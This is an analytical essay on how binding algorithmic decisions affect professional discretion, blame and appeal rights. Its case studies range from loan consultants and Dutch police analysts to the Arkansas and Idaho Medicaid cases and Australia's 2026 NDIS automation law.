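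Another study in Senegal comes closer to taking a choice away from professionals. Tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and an algorithm chose the other half. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, report that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. Inspectors may have put less work into cases they hadn't chosen. Brockmeyer reported in an earlier abstract that observable differences between the cases could not explain why fewer of the algorithm's audits went ahead. But inspectors may also have known things about the firms that the data didn't record, and dropped cases that looked unpromising. Brockmeyer and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, citing inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

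### Pride, applicants and practice

The buyer in the model cares only about which product goes on the shelf and how hard she has to work, so she feels no pride in being right or embarrassment at being overruled. Evidence from professional tennis suggests that these feelings can be strong enough to reverse the prediction about effort. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge an umpire's line call, and the camera system Hawk-Eye could overturn it. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) found that umpires' mistakes on balls within 10 centimetres of the line then fell by 8%. Had the umpires cared only about the final result, they could have relaxed and let the cameras correct them.

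But umpires also changed which mistakes they made. When an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play stops and players can't resume the point where it left off, which angers them and the crowd. After Hawk-Eye arrived, umpires called more of the closest balls in, and their mistakes on balls that landed up to 2 centimetres out rose by 34%. A benefits officer whose refusals a system might publicly reverse could likewise become more careful, or could simply approve more claims.

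If the system replaces an assessor's judgement before anyone sees it, she doesn't have to fear being corrected publicly. Her agency could ask her to record a level before she saw the algorithm's, and then compare the two. That might encourage her to take care, but if managers treated every disagreement as an error, she would learn to predict the algorithm's answer instead of assessing the applicant.

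Tournaments have since replaced most line judges with cameras. KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025) reports that at Wimbledon in July 2025 somebody accidentally switched the system off for three points, and it failed to call a ball that had clearly landed out. According to PBS's *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, the club's chief executive partly blamed the umpire and two officials who should have told him that the system was down. One incident can't show that anyone's attention had slipped, but organisations may still need staff to notice when a system fails at work the staff used to do.

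The model also leaves out the applicant. *B* measures what the organisation gains, and an insurer may gain most from the option that is worst for a patient. In that case, a low *α* means that the worker's preferred option costs the insurer money, perhaps because she has sided with the patient. In the model, her disagreement is a reason to take the decision away from her. No one in the model can appeal, so a mistake that neither the worker nor the system detects is final.

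Finally, the model covers only one decision, so it does not show how workers who make little effort for years may lose the ability to decide well. Dell'Acqua cites Matthew Beane's 2019 study of training in robotic surgery to support the claim that delegating too much can erode skill, but his own experiment lasted only about an hour and could not test that claim.

The shop example can at least illustrate the effect of such a loss. Suppose that *α* is 0.9 and that after years without practice, effort is twice as burdensome for the buyer. If the shop then gives her back the final say, her effort will be 0.375 instead of 0.75, and the shop will get 0.65 instead of 0.80. That is still more than the 0.61 it would get by leaving the software in charge, but less than the 0.725 it got with the software in charge while she still had her skills. If Australia restores the override in 2027, assessors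 who joined after November 2025 will never have had to decide when to depart from the algorithm's funding level.

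## What happens to experts who must present decisions they cannot change

An assessor who must adopt a system's result usually still has to explain it to the applicant. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, followed three groups of experts in this position: loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. In each company, management gave the experts' central decision to a machine-learning system but left them to present its results. None of the experts got the decision back, but the seed sorters and recruiters gained influence over the people they advised, while the loan consultants lost some.

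### How the researchers compared three companies

The three researchers were each studying one company when they noticed, in their research group's discussions, that they were seeing the same problem. They used observation, interviews, informal conversations and company documents. The "clients" in their study are the people to whom the experts present decisions. The decisions are about the clients themselves only at the bank.

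| | Bank | Plant breeder | Consumer goods firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 135,000 | About 3,000 | Over 200,000 |
| Fieldwork | January 2019 – January 2025 | March 2021 – April 2023 | October 2018 – April 2022 |
| Days of observation | About 31 | About 170 | About 180 |
| Experts interviewed | 55 loan consultants | 15 seed sorters | 35 recruiters |
| Clients interviewed | 15 customers | 8 supply chain managers | 21 senior managers |

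The recruiters and senior managers add up to 56, but the text of the paper gives 46 interviews and conversations at that firm. The discrepancy matters little because the findings don't depend on counts. A more important limitation is that the bank and the consumer goods firm adopted their systems before the fieldwork began, so the accounts of how their staff used to decide must rest largely on memory.

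### The loan consultants' invented reasons

The bank's loan consultants once had wide discretion within a few standard rules, such as refusing anyone who was unemployed or too deep in debt. In borderline cases, they might grant the loan at a higher interest rate. When they refused a loan, they usually pointed to a reason the customer could recognise, such as existing debts, and argued that another loan would make things worse.

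In 2017 management decided to rely entirely on a system that predicted creditworthiness from past customers' data. Consultants typed in the customer's details and clicked "make a decision", and the system either refused the loan or approved it and set the terms. Managers expected the system to reduce defaults because they thought it would be more consistent and objective than the consultants.

With each refusal, the system produced a page of bullet points that approximated its reasons. These often puzzled the consultants. One complained that the system had refused someone with an above-average income and no debts because of an "unstable financial situation".

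Consultants hid this page from customers, for instance by not turning the screen towards them, and gave their own reasons for the decision. Mayer and colleagues call this *masking*, which means hiding the system's output and explaining the decision from the expert's own knowledge. One consultant found it convenient to say that inflation or the currency markets had led the bank to set new thresholds, since the customer couldn't know otherwise. In a meeting the researcher watched, a consultant blamed a problem in the customer's credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about.

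The consultants feared for their jobs because customers who realised that a consultant only typed in their details might enter them online themselves. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, drew on more than 60 interviews at a loan-consulting company and likewise found employees protecting their professional identity from a system they couldn't directly interact with. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Mayer worked on both.

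An invented reason can do a customer lasting harm. The man in the meeting might spend weeks looking for an error in his credit record without addressing what had counted against him, perhaps irregular spending. Reading out the bullet points would have been more honest, although they were only an approximation.

Customers rarely argued, because most applied for a loan only once or a few times in several years and assumed the consultant knew best. Those who found the explanation implausible could try another bank. The consultants therefore heard little criticism and kept masking the system. When the researcher returned in 2025, the bank's managers had begun to worry. Its business depended on personal advice, and the consultants had masked the system to keep customers from feeling that the technology did everything. One manager feared that customers who felt this way would go to a digital bank.

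### Seed sorters who learned to read the machine

The plant breeder's seed sorters used to put their hands into bags of seed, rub the seeds and judge them by touch and sight. They then chose among 150 sorting parameters, such as colour and shape, and estimated how many seeds would remain. Supply chain managers, who organised shipping and decided which buyer got which seed, mostly trusted the sorters but sometimes objected. One manager worried that removing much of a tomato batch would leave too little for an Eastern European order.

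In 2017 the board decided to invest in a system that assessed each seed from X-ray, chlorophyll and light-based images. A developer said the machine would "see" the quality that sorters had been guessing at. It sorted the seeds as soon as it had assessed them, so nobody could overrule it. The sorters now loaded the machine, switched it on and off and cleaned the floor. They also had to explain its results to the supply chain managers, using a graph and a report on each batch's main features.

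At first the sorters masked the system too. When they didn't know why it had rejected much of a batch, they looked for visible defects and blamed the colour or size. But managers needed to know where to send the remaining seed, and they couldn't work that out from "colour". They rang to ask for details, and one complained in a team meeting.

Meanwhile, the sorters watched the machine every day and noticed features in its images that they had never used before. Uneven chlorophyll, for example, can mean that seeds will germinate at different times. The sorters began reviewing the images with managers, asking where each batch was going and relating what they saw to the climate there. These conversations grew into weekly meetings. The sorters also ran small studies comparing image features with results in the field. Mayer and colleagues call this practice *enhancing*, which means adding newly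 developed expertise to the system's output to make its decisions easier to understand and accept.

These explanations were better grounded than the earlier ones, but a feature that predicts late germination isn't necessarily what made the machine reject a seed. This distinction hardly matters for planning a shipment, but it matters more when a buyer complains, because managers used the sorters' readings as proof that the seed was good and sometimes refused refunds by saying the buyer hadn't looked after it. The buyer then had to accept the seller's interpretation of the seller's own images. The machine may well have been right in most of these disputes. One sorter admitted sometimes disagreeing with it and then hearing from buyers that the seed was good.

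### Recruiters who displayed the scores

The consumer goods firm's recruiters chose candidates for interview from their CVs, letters and test scores, and briefed senior managers for ten minutes before each interview. The managers thought they were better judges of who would succeed in their own departments, and some accused recruiters of wasting their time. This was a serious problem for the recruiters because their appraisals depended on how many of their candidates passed the interview.

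In mid-2018 the firm's human resources managers introduced a system that predicted candidates' suitability from their personality traits, using patterns that linked those traits to employees' performance. Recruiters lost access to CVs and letters, and clicked a "filter out" button to reject candidates based on a set threshold. One recruiter said the aim was to make hiring as fair and objective as possible and to give recruiters data to use against managers' vague objections.

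For the firm as a whole, the system's decision worked like an approval requirement. Senior managers could still turn down a candidate the system had passed, but they never met the ones it had rejected.

Unlike the loan consultants, who hid their system, the recruiters put theirs on their slides. Mayer and colleagues call this *showcasing*, which means presenting the output openly as the basis for the decision and leaving out the expert's own judgement. Recruiters displayed personality scores and a word cloud of each candidate's traits, though one admitted to having no idea why the system had chosen those words. The data impressed managers at first, but in 2019 they began asking what it meant. One asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad. When told it was low, the manager asked why and said the number was hard to understand without a reference point.

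At the end of 2019, the recruiters began four months of work with the developers on a new automatic report. They wrote a description for each score and decided which high- and low-performing employees to compare candidates with. They also asked that the report suggest interview questions about a candidate's weaker traits. This is *calibrating*, or adjusting the output itself to make it clearer and more convincing while it still appears free of human judgement.

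The managers liked the new report and started basing interview questions on it. One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but favoured hiring her, partly because she had the highest score. Mayer and colleagues suspect that the recruiters may eventually suffer, because managers can't value expertise they don't know exists, but the fieldwork ended too early to tell. One recruiter already dreamed of letting "the tool speak for itself". The new report helped managers understand the candidates they met but did not help those the system had filtered out.

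### Why the experts fared differently

Mayer and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to two features of the experts' relationships with clients. Experts whose clients valued their knowledge saw the system as a threat and hid it, whereas the recruiters, whose clients did not value theirs, saw it as support. Regular contact with clients determined whether the experts found out that their explanations weren't working.

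| Experts | Clients saw their knowledge as special | Regular contact with the same clients | First practice | Later practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants | Yes | No | Masking | Masking |
| Seed sorters | Yes | Yes | Masking | Enhancing |
| Recruiters | No | Yes | Showcasing | Calibrating |

The explanation is plausible, but three companies are too few to separate the effects of these two features from those of other differences between the companies. One difference that may matter just as much is how much people still had left to decide. The supply chain managers still had to decide where to send seed, and the senior managers whom to hire, so a good explanation helped them do their jobs. A customer refused a loan could only decide whether to try elsewhere. Someone applying for public home care is in a similar position, but has no competing provider of public funding to turn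 to.

Mayer and colleagues define an expert as having authority when clients accept her decisions and advice. By that definition, the seed sorters gained authority, though they still couldn't save a seed that the machine rejected. Their power to decide had shifted to where the remaining seed should go. The recruiters gained a little of a designer's power, because the benchmarks they chose affected how managers saw every candidate, but the system still decided who got an interview.

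### Police analysts who replaced the predictions

Experts who explain a system's output can gain much more power if nobody checks their explanations. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes how this happened in the Dutch police. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives a longer account of the same research, which included 33 formal interviews and 565 hours of observation between October 2016 and April 2019.

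The police had developed the Crime Anticipation System, which used three years of data to predict where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. It displayed its predictions as coloured squares on a map. The predictions were advisory, so local police managers could send patrols wherever they liked. But they never really looked at the map, and left that to intelligence officers, low-status staff who had previously searched police databases on request.

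The officers began by copying out every prediction, which meant choosing from a drop-down menu 168 times a week. Managers found the lists too long to use. The officers then tried to find out why the system made each prediction. The data scientists gave them a list of the system's variables, but couldn't tell them which ones had mattered most in a given case. They argued that the calculation probably went beyond human reasoning. When an officer reported that the system was predicting car burglaries in areas closed to cars, a data scientist replied that there was a car park there.

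The claim that nobody could explain the predictions deserves some doubt. Waardenburg describes the model as a logistic regression with 47 predictive variables. A standard logistic regression multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results, so an analyst can work out which variables raised a particular square's score most. This wouldn't prove what causes burglaries there, but it would have answered much of the officers' question. Part of the difficulty was probably organisational, since the data scientists worked in another building and met the officers only about twice a year.

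The officers instead consulted police records and colleagues who knew the streets. They cut the lists to five time slots and two locations, deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details such as outdated locks. Managers found this much more useful and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. When the station won an award for a 47% fall in burglaries, the managers largely credited the algorithm, although Waardenburg notes that burglary may have fallen for other reasons.

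Eventually the officers stopped relying on the predictions. They asked their local IT desk for a simple Excel tool that displayed past patterns, used it to reach their own conclusions and sometimes checked the algorithm for support. The head of their department told them not to bother police managers with these choices. The officers cut their presentation to one slide of advice and did not name a source. Managers usually followed the advice, unaware that the officers had replaced the algorithm's judgement with their own.

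The managers approved proposals they had not examined, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. They set aside time for the officers' presentations but spent it checking their phones. The officers gained real authority over patrols without a formal right to direct them. At this station, the designers lost influence to the officers who acted as intermediaries between them and the users, whereas Fest et al. (2023) describe policing as shifting towards the system-level bureaucracy of Bovens and Zouridis.

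The officers used more sources than the algorithm and could spot an absurd prediction, but this doesn't show that their advice was better. They also undid one of the designers' safeguards. The police had left data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling, but managers wanted names, and the officers sometimes added possible suspects who had been active in the area. A person they named could attract police attention because of an officer's guess, while the managers believed the name came from an algorithm.

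The loan consultants and seed sorters could not have done this, because their systems' results took effect whatever they told anyone.

### Discretion in the answers

Staff who must accept a result may still influence it through the data they enter. In Poland's job centres, profiling used 24 answers. The software took eight from existing records and the counsellor had to enter the rest, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Some questions were open-ended and could prompt long replies, but the counsellor had to match each reply to one of the listed answers, each of which carried a score. For example, a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin.

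Suppose a man replies that he has no car, a bad back and a mother he can't leave alone. All three obstacles are on the list, but the counsellor can choose only one. In this invented example, transport adds two points to his score, health adds four and caring adds eight. He has 55 points from his other answers, and anyone with 60 or more goes into the third profile, where people get very little help. Choosing "caring" would put him there, while either of the other answers would keep him in the second profile.

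None of these answers is a lie, so the counsellor has discretion even if she follows every instruction. She might influence the man's prospects more here than through her official power to change his profile, which Polish clerks used in fewer than one case in a hundred. But she can use this influence deliberately only if she knows how the software scores each answer. Otherwise, her choice may still decide his profile without either of them knowing.

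Staff who fear trouble may choose their answers carefully rather than override the system, because managers are less likely to notice. They could also be tempted to record false answers. An Australian assessor whose delegate returns an assessment for amendment might feel the same temptation. If some assessors stretch answers and others refuse, applicants with scrupulous assessors will do worse.

Organisations can remove this discretion by collecting the data without staff. The seed sorters entered no data because the machine took its own images. The bank's consultants did type in their customers' details, but a salary is less open to interpretation than a jobseeker's main obstacle to finding work.

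### Who takes the blame

Entering the data also makes staff easier to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes cases in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had only limited control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. They had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that helped set off the accident. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that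 the operators' actions made it worse, but objects to considering them in isolation from the plant's design and management.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning, except from patients' reports of pain. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

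A loan refusal is private, and the customer may never learn that it was a mistake. The bank's consultants presented the system's decisions as their own, which made them look responsible and shielded the system from questions, as a crumple zone would, but customers suffered most of the harm. The consultants could still suffer later if a scandal broke over wrongful refusals, because they had given customers false reasons.

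The system had the opposite effect for the recruiters. Senior managers had blamed them for weak candidates, and the recruiters could now point to the scores instead. The Dutch intelligence officers had influence without matching responsibility. Managers credited the algorithm with the fall in burglaries, and might also have blamed it for bad advice that the officers had written.

At the plant breeder, the blame could fall on the buyer. Elish describes a similar pattern in early tests of Google's self-driving cars. The company attributed nearly all accidents to human drivers, although its cars may have moved in ways those drivers didn't expect. If the seed machine passed a bad batch and the buyer got no refund, the buyer would be in the crumple zone. The blame would be fair if the buyer had stored the seed badly.

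The families suing over nH Predict allege that managers punished staff for departing from its predictions. That would be different from a moral crumple zone, in which people take the blame for a system's failures.

Elish's idea fits Australia's home care assessors better, although it came from sudden accidents and the assessors face a steady run of disputed results. The health department answered complaints by pointing to what assessors had entered, so an assessor can look responsible for how the algorithm weighted her answers, which somebody else chose. To prove she was not at fault, she would have to show that the algorithm had given too little weight to a correct answer. For the first eleven months after the override ended, nobody outside the department could check that.

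## What people can do about a decision no one may change

Australia's home care assessors could not check how the algorithm weighted their answers, and applicants who dispute a result start with even less information. They have to find out that a system decided their case, get the reasons for the decision, correct any wrong facts and reach someone who can change the outcome, while managing in the meantime. Requiring staff to follow the system's result makes most of this harder, as disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho found when software cut their care. Australia plans to start setting disability budgets by formula in April 2027.

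### From the letter to the hearing

Suppose a man with multiple sclerosis gets 40 hours of help at home each week. A nurse carries out his yearly assessment, and his hours are then cut to 25 in a letter with her name on it. He would naturally conclude that she thought he needed less help, and he might ask his doctor to write to her. But if she only typed his answers into a system that set the hours, she may agree with the doctor and still be unable to change the decision.

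Once a man learns that software cut his care hours from 40 to 25, he needs to know why, which may take several people to explain. The nurse knows what she recorded, the designers know how much each answer counted, and the managers know why they assigned 25 hours to that result. He needs to see this year's answers beside last year's and learn which difference led to the cut. A letter saying only that his "level of need" has fallen gives him nothing specific to dispute.

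Checking the answers on the form may be the most useful thing he can do, because they may be the only part of the decision that anyone can correct. The nurse may have recorded that he dresses himself, for example, when he can do so only on his good days. A new fact, such as an injury to his wife, who used to lift him, helps only if the form has a question about it.

If a nurse sets a patient's hours of care herself, she or her manager could correct an obvious mistake after a phone call. If an automated system sets the hours and neither of them may change the result, the patient has to appeal, and the appeal is of little use if the person who hears it must apply the same formula.

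He also needs care while he waits. Both American cases concern Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which states run under federal rules. A state must usually give at least ten days' notice before it cuts someone's services. If the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, the services generally continue until the hearing is decided, though the state may try to recover their cost if the person loses. This protection matters more when staff may not change the system's decision, because nobody can settle the dispute before the hearing. But it helps only people who understand the notice in time to ask for a hearing before the cut.

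### Arkansas: a formula in place of the nurses

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers to help older and physically disabled people who might otherwise need a nursing home. Until January 2016, nurses assessed each person with a long questionnaire and used their own judgement to set the weekly hours of care. After that, an algorithm used the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups. The group determined the hours, and nurses could no longer add any.

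Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of care a week, the most the programme allowed. The algorithm cut this to 32, although her condition had not improved. Colin Lecher, who described her case in The Verge in 2018, reported that the algorithm used about 60 facts about each person and that small differences in a few of them could remove dozens of hours a month.

Some of the mistakes were in the answers assessors recorded. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the person had no foot. A nurse with discretion would hardly have cut someone's care for that reason, and a careful second assessment could have corrected the answer.

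Other mistakes were in the software. Lecher reported that the company that installed it had used a version that failed to account for diabetes. The state's system also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect results, mostly too few hours. Somebody with cerebral palsy could have checked every answer on the form and found nothing wrong. These faults became known after lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas went to court and the algorithm's designer had to explain how it worked.

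Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued the state's Department of Human Services in early 2017. They argued that it had adopted the algorithm unlawfully, because its public notice of the new rules left out the change in how it would set their hours. A trial judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily stopped the department from using the algorithm to cut the plaintiffs' care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, decided in November 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld his order. It accepted evidence that people with too little help had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and missed treatment, and that later compensation could not undo this harm.

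In May 2018 Griffen invalidated the rule and barred the department from using the algorithm. The department tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, which he also blocked. In 2019 the state moved to a different assessment and standards that set a number of minutes for each task, such as bathing or preparing a meal. A recipient can check these times more easily than a score, since she knows how long it takes to get her into the shower. But the standards are still a formula, and they can allow 15 minutes for someone who needs 40.

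Like the Polish tribunal that ruled on job centre profiles, Griffen decided that officials had made the rule in the wrong way. He did not decide whether the algorithm measured need accurately. His ruling helped every recipient, including people who had never appealed, but it left the state free to adopt another formula if it gave proper notice.

### Idaho: bad data and unexplained budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities gave each person a yearly budget. An assessor scored the person's abilities and needs, and a "budget tool" calculated the budget from the scores. When budgets fell, participants asked why, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. They sued in January 2012 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people.

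The first rulings dealt with the notices, which gave participants' new budgets without adequately explaining why they had been cut. Federal judge Lynn Winmill ordered the state to restore budgets it had cut without proper notice, and a federal appeals court upheld his order in 2015. Participants therefore kept their support while the larger dispute continued, a better result than most people get when they appeal against a formula.

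In March 2016 Winmill ruled on the tool itself. The state had built it from past participants' records, but had thrown out about two-thirds of the records because they were incomplete or contained obvious errors, so the formula was based on a small group who may not have resembled the other participants. According to Richard Eppink, the ACLU lawyer who led the case, the state's own tests had also found unexplained differences between regions, and the participants' experts found basic statistical flaws.

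Winmill held that the tool produced arbitrary results, and that using it to set budgets violated the right to due process in the US Constitution. He ordered the state to fix the tool and test it regularly. He also found the appeal process inadequate. Many participants had intellectual disabilities and could not dispute a budget calculation on their own, so the state had to make sure they could get suitable representatives.

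The ruling helped with nearly every step of a challenge, from the explanation in the letter to the budget formula itself. But it came more than four years after the participants sued, and replacing the formula took longer still. A settlement in early 2017 required Idaho to develop a new way of setting budgets. The state chose a different questionnaire, the Supports Intensity Scale, and then spent years working on the model that would convert its results into budgets.

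### Who approves an Australian disability budget

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care, equipment and home modifications. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs the scheme, which had 774,456 participants in March 2026 (Parliamentary Library, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*, 2026). Software currently helps staff draft a participant's plan, and staff can amend the draft before approving it.

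Under the new system, an assessor will hold what one manager called a "guided semi-structured conversation" with the participant, using a tool called I-CAN. A questionnaire will cover the person's home and circumstances, and people with complex needs may have further assessments. I-CAN describes what help someone needs but not which NDIS services would meet those needs. A separate "budget method", which the government will set out in rules, will be used to calculate the person's funding from the assessment.

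The agency explained this to several hundred of its Queensland staff on 13 November 2025. One of them asked who would decide the funding. According to *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025), the answer was that the assessor would not decide and the delegate who signed the plan could not alter the budget. The delegate could only accept the assessment behind the budget or ask for another. A director said the budget was "not a recommendation", unlike the figures from the existing software.

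An agency spokesperson told Lyons that "it is not an automated system", because trained and accredited assessors would carry out the assessments. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) says that NDIA delegates would approve each person's total budget.

These statements are compatible with what staff heard. People will collect the answers, and the person who approves the result will have formal authority over an amount she can't choose. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from a technology institute at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that human involvement makes a system less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome. By that standard, the budget is automated even though the assessment is partly human.

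A delegate who can reject an assessment has some influence, like the Australian home care delegates who can return one for amendment. How much influence she has will depend on whether she can recognise a bad assessment from the file and on how qualified the assessors are. Managers told staff that a background in health care or experience of disability would be "highly desirable but not mandatory", while the organisation that accredits I-CAN assessors normally requires some professional qualification.

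### What a tribunal could change

Participants who disagree with a plan can ask the agency to review it and then apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that can currently rewrite the plan. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new NDIS cases to the tribunal, 76% more than the year before. Lyons reported that the agency's decision changed in 73% of cases.

At the November briefing, a manager passed on legal advice that the tribunal would lose most of this power. If a participant convinced the tribunal that an assessment was wrong, it could order the agency to do a new one. Another manager said the agency would also have no duty to consider independent medical evidence when it made the plan.

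The government's published description is somewhat more generous. Under it, the tribunal will have the same powers as the delegate. It can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the budget rules correctly, and it can arrange a new assessment of some or all of those needs. It can also review other choices, such as who manages the money and which parts of it the person must spend on a particular service. The Department of Social Services (2024) had earlier gone further, saying that all aspects of a decision to approve someone's supports would be open to review.

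The tribunal can therefore sometimes do more than order a new assessment. If the delegate has used last year's prices by mistake, for example, the tribunal should be able to correct the sum. But having the delegate's powers is much less useful when the delegate has so few. Even after examining every part of the decision, the tribunal may have to approve whatever amount the rules produce.

Participants will at least be able to check the answers. The agency must give them a copy of their needs assessment report, according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS Insights 2024-25* (2025). They can ask for a replacement assessment, but the new one may find that they need less support.

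### What the 2026 Act automates

In May 2026 the government introduced a bill on automation and the new way of planning. Parliament passed it on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). Under the commencement dates in the original bill, the sections on automation and planning took effect on 27 August. No participant has a budget under the new method yet. The government had planned to start in mid-2026, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) gives the start date as 1 April 2027.

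The Act lets the agency's chief executive arrange for computer programs to make specified decisions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) lists four sections of the law where this is already possible. Three concern claims and payments, and the fourth concerns how the agency groups supports in existing plans. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims and payments a day, and a program could, for instance, reject a claim that would take someone over budget. The minister can add other sections, but either house of Parliament can reject the addition.

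Programs may take decisions that involve discretion or judgement, which Brennan and colleagues believe no Australian law had expressly allowed before. The chief executive must first publish rules stating which circumstances always lead to which outcome. A program must be able to establish those circumstances objectively, and a person decides any case outside them. The department gives the example of approving a cheap piece of equipment that is on an agreed list and fits the person's plan. This is closer to removing discretion from easy cases than to having a program exercise it, though the effect depends largely on which cases the chief executive considers easy.

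The Act affects each step of a challenge to one of these automated decisions:

| Step | What the Act provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that a program decided | Any notice the law already requires must mention the program | No new notice where the law required none; a decision stands even if the notice fails to mention the program |
| Getting reasons | The agency must publish which sections it automates and the rules for judgements | No new duty to explain the result in a person's own case |
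| Correcting the result | The chief executive may substitute a better decision and backdate it to the original date | No one else may do so, and the chief executive has no duty to consider a request |
| Appealing | The same rights as if the chief executive had made the decision | No new right where none existed |

Brennan and colleagues object most strongly to the third row. Staff who notice a mistake can't substitute the right decision themselves, so every request has to reach the chief executive of an agency with three-quarters of a million participants. The department says it kept the power with the chief executive so that one person would clearly be responsible for automation. That is a sensible reason to let only the chief executive switch a program on, but it doesn't explain why a junior official shouldn't fix a wrongly rejected claim for a wheelchair repair.

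Their submission also warned that people might lose the agency's internal review, because the law treats the program's decisions as the chief executive's own, and she cannot normally review a decision she made herself. The memorandum addresses this concern by describing a provision that allows her to review these decisions personally.

The new budget method is not on the list of decisions that a program may take, and the department says it needs to do more work before deciding whether to add it. But a program needs no authorisation under the Act if it only helps a person decide, such as by performing calculations. If a delegate signs a budget that software has calculated, the agency can treat the decision as hers, even though she has no power to change the amount. The new duties to tell people about the program and to publish its use would then not apply, nor would the chief executive's power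 to replace its decisions. A participant could therefore have fewer protections than if the program had made the decision.

Some amendments did respond to critics. The agency must publish its proposed rules for automated judgements at least seven days before adopting them. If it doesn't decide within 90 days whether to reassess someone's plan, the law treats the request as refused, so the person can seek a review. An independent review in 2029 must consider how the changes have affected appeal rights, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that the government has also asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies.

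### Why running the tool again may not help

Suppose a woman needs 40 hours of support a week. The budget rules give too little weight to night-time help, so even with a perfect assessment she would get only 28 hours. Her assessor also fails to record that she has trouble swallowing, which reduces the first result to 24 hours. She is 16 hours short, 12 because of the rules and four because of the assessor's omission.

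If *N* is the support she needs, *x* the recorded answers, *x*\* the accurate answers and *f* the formula, her shortfall has two parts:

*N* − *f*(*x*) = [*f*(*x*\*) − *f*(*x*)] + [*N* − *f*(*x*\*)]

A new assessment can remove the first part by replacing *x* with *x*\*, but it leaves the second part unchanged, just as it would not correct a wrong weight in the home care algorithm. A specialist's report that she needs 40 hours would help only if it showed that an answer was wrong.

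Correcting the answers can even leave a person with fewer hours. If a sympathetic assessor had exaggerated her difficulties, she might first have been given 33 hours, still seven too few. An accurate reassessment would take away five of those hours.

The Australian law makes the second part especially hard to challenge. It lets the budget method give someone more or less than a support costs, and it allows maximum amounts for particular kinds of support. A tribunal could therefore find that the woman's budget doesn't cover the help she needs and still find no legal error. The minister must consider the scheme's finances when setting the method, so some of these gaps may be deliberate.

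Appeals would also become a poorer guide to how well the system works. When a tribunal can change the amount itself, a run of successful appeals from people with the same condition suggests that the agency is underestimating what they need. If the tribunal can correct only the answers and the arithmetic, those people will lose, or a lawyer will advise them not to appeal. The agency's decision now changes in 73% of cases, and that share could fall sharply without anyone's budget becoming more accurate.

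People who want to change the formula itself have to challenge the rules or persuade the government to rewrite them. Australians would find it harder to repeat the Idaho case, because their constitution contains no general right to due process. They could argue that the budget rules go beyond what the Act permits, but the Act permits a great deal. Parliament can also reject new rules when the minister makes them, but nobody will have received a budget by then, so the people the formula serves badly may not yet know who they are.

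## Rules that allow limited overrides

When a formula serves people badly, they have to wait for someone to rewrite it unless somebody has the power to override it in their case. An agency can grant that power without making the formula's result merely advisory. It can ask staff for written reasons, have them refer doubtful results to a senior or central unit, allow changes in only one direction, list the exceptions in advance, or limit the number of overrides. The table compares each rule with a fully binding result.

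| Rule | Who gains authority | Error it mainly reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Frontline staff, and managers who read the reasons | Wrong results that staff can explain | Staff accept bad results to avoid the writing |
| Referral | The senior or central unit | Wrong results in difficult cases | Staff don't refer, or a queue builds up |
| One direction only | Frontline staff, for one kind of change | Results that are too low, if staff may only raise them | More results end up too high |
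| Listed exceptions | Whoever writes the list | Known gaps in the formula | The list leaves someone out, or a vague entry lets anything in |
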